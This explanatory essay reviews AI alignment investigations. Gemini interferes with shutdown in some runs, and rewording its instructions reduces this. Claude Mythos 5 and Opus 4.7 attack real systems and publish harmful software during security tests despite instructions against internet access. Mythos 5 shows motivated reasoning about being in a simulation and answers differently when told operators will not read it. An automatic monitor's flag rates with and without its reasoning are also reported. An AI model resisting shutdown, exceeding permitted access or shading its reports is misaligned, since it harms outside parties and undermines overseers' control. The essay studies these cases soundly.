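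"Complied" means that Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, so the other 93% of the original runs include harmless actions, such as submitting answers early, as well as attempts to interfere with the shutdown. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it had written in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. This suggested an explanation, and the investigators reworded the instructions to test whether the conflict between finishing the task and complying was a cause. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate under the clarified instructions is probably below 0.3%, compared with 16% under the warning alone. Unless clearer wording can itself provoke resistance, at least 98% of the failures under the warning would not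 have happened under the clarified instructions. This effect is large enough to explain single cases too, because the wording very probably made the difference in any given failure. The investigators, who belonged to an interpretability team, established this without looking inside the model.

The investigation did not establish exactly what was unclear to Gemini. Gemini had sometimes issued no command at all, thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown, so the new instructions also told it to keep asking for problems. In 89% of the failures after the advance warning, Gemini had also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A firm instruction could have removed that suspicion as well as any doubt about priorities.

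The results are also compatible with some desire to keep running. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models may see that staying on is useful for their goals but give more weight to explicit instructions. The last condition in the table is the best evidence against a strong desire of this kind, because Gemini complied every time once its work was done, even though nothing in that condition gave shutdown priority. The threat of replacement was a weaker test because the instructions given with it already produced full compliance. A more sensitive test would have added the threat to the advance warning, under which 16% of runs failed. If a desire to survive contributed to those failures, adding the threat should increase them.

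In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. When Google DeepMind's investigators tried Palisade's wording in their test, it worked less well than their own. This casts doubt on the idea that one sentence will secure compliance everywhere, but not on the finding that wording matters. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete tasks.

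### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a report on four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside computers installed it.

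Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation, conceding that it had relied on what Claude said it believed. The company now says that Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that Claude was reckless about possible harm.

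The July explanation relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning. In it, Mythos 5 described 72% of the results of its commands as part of a simulation and clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. At one point it wrote that publishing the software in the real repository would not be okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. The reasoning was persuasive, whether or not it caused the behaviour. An automatic monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

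To test whether the evidence supported that reading, the researchers showed each result on its own to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. So the model could recognise the signs, and something about the original's situation led it to read them differently. This might have been bias or a reasonable prior, because only the original had read that there was no internet access. If a reasoner starts with odds of 99 to 1 for a simulation, and each result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, then a simulation is still favoured by about 25 to 1 after one result, but the real internet is favoured by about 2.6 to 1 after four independent results. A strong prior can therefore justify Mythos 5's first conclusions much better than its later ones, although the results were not fully independent, since one very elaborate simulation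 could have produced them all.

The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the software, almost none did. It was also twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when promised that its operators would not read the answer. These comparisons show that something besides the evidence affected what Mythos 5 said, but they don't show what made it act.

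In reruns of the episode, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time. Adding signs of a real system just before it committed to the plan raised that share to 88%, but the share of reruns in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter it.

The added signs may hardly have changed Mythos 5's beliefs, so they don't show that those beliefs made no difference. When asked afterwards, it acknowledged a possible effect on real people or systems in 17% of the reruns with added signs and 10% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet did change its behaviour. In those reruns it never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation may therefore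 have been right that believing it was in a simulation was one of the causes, but it left out why Mythos 5 went on believing this.

Anthropic suspects that momentum was part of the reason. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. This is good evidence that a few steps of the model's own activity weaken the effect of an instruction, but it doesn't establish whether they also distort how the model interprets evidence.

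The internal measurements are the weakest evidence. One tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, produced signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated. Its descriptions can be false, and Anthropic calls such findings weakly suggestive. At most they support the claim that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. To show that such doubts affected its actions, researchers would have to change the internal activity, for example by activation steering.

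A search of the training records found no single cause either. A version of the model trained more to accept limits, such as some tasks being impossible, averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This supports the claim that such training makes biased reasoning less common, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 continued at a particular step.

### Permission and a lucky stop

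Reruns of incidents involving two other models in the same investigation show how much this method can establish about a single event. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and its reasoning showed that it knew the company was real. It went on to interact with the company's system in about 69% of unaltered reruns, and about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

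So permission made a difference, but further proof that the company was real did not. This fits the explanation that Opus 4.7 went ahead because it believed it was authorised. But it raised the question of authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns, so it may never have considered it. A prohibition would stop both a model that wrongly believed it had permission and one that had never considered the question.

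An unreleased research model also attacked a real system, but stopped after it recognised a company's name. The obvious explanation is that it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the name was fictitious, and it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. The real name therefore made stopping possible, but the model was still much more likely to continue. The reruns don't explain why it stopped on this occasion when it usually would not have. If it had continued, the explanation that it was determined to finish its task would have sounded just as convincing.

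### When a model's answers and actions disagree

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulated environment.

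After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These edits clearly changed the model's answers, unlike the added signs in Anthropic's reruns. If those answers reflect what the model concluded while working, the edits count against the explanation that it attacked because it had concluded that the maintainer was simulated. But the answers may not reflect this, because a direct question can prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise make. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm.

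Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", partly because all the clearly invalid arguments they found pointed to a simulation. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it is almost no evidence either way. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability does not explain Mythos 5's errors.

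A desire to finish the task would produce one-sided errors, but Claude's training could also produce them. As Anthropic points out, much of that training takes place in simulations, so Claude may tend to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. That would be a poor prior for the real internet, but Claude would have it whether or not it helped with the task.

### A cause and a plausible reading

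The shutdown investigation identified a cause because the competing explanations predicted different results. If Gemini's main goal was to finish its maths, it should accept a shutdown once the maths was done, and it did. The permission tests on Opus 4.7 also identified a factor that affected the attack. The explanation that Mythos 5 misread the evidence because it wanted to continue is still only plausible, since a habit of assuming that situations are simulated predicts most of the same errors.

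Anthropic came closest to separating them with the unreleased research model. When the instructions allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun soon after its original target had disappeared. In reruns from the point where it debated whether the internet was real, it gave up 40% of the time. Having no way to quit therefore helped keep it going. But these results don't show how the model interpreted the evidence.

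A better test would reverse which conclusion lets the model finish its task. Researchers could give Mythos 5 the same mixed evidence, in a sealed environment, with a harmless task that it may complete only if the internet is real. If it wants to finish, it should exaggerate the signs that the internet is real. If it has a habit of assuming simulations, it should still explain those signs away, even though this stops it from finishing.
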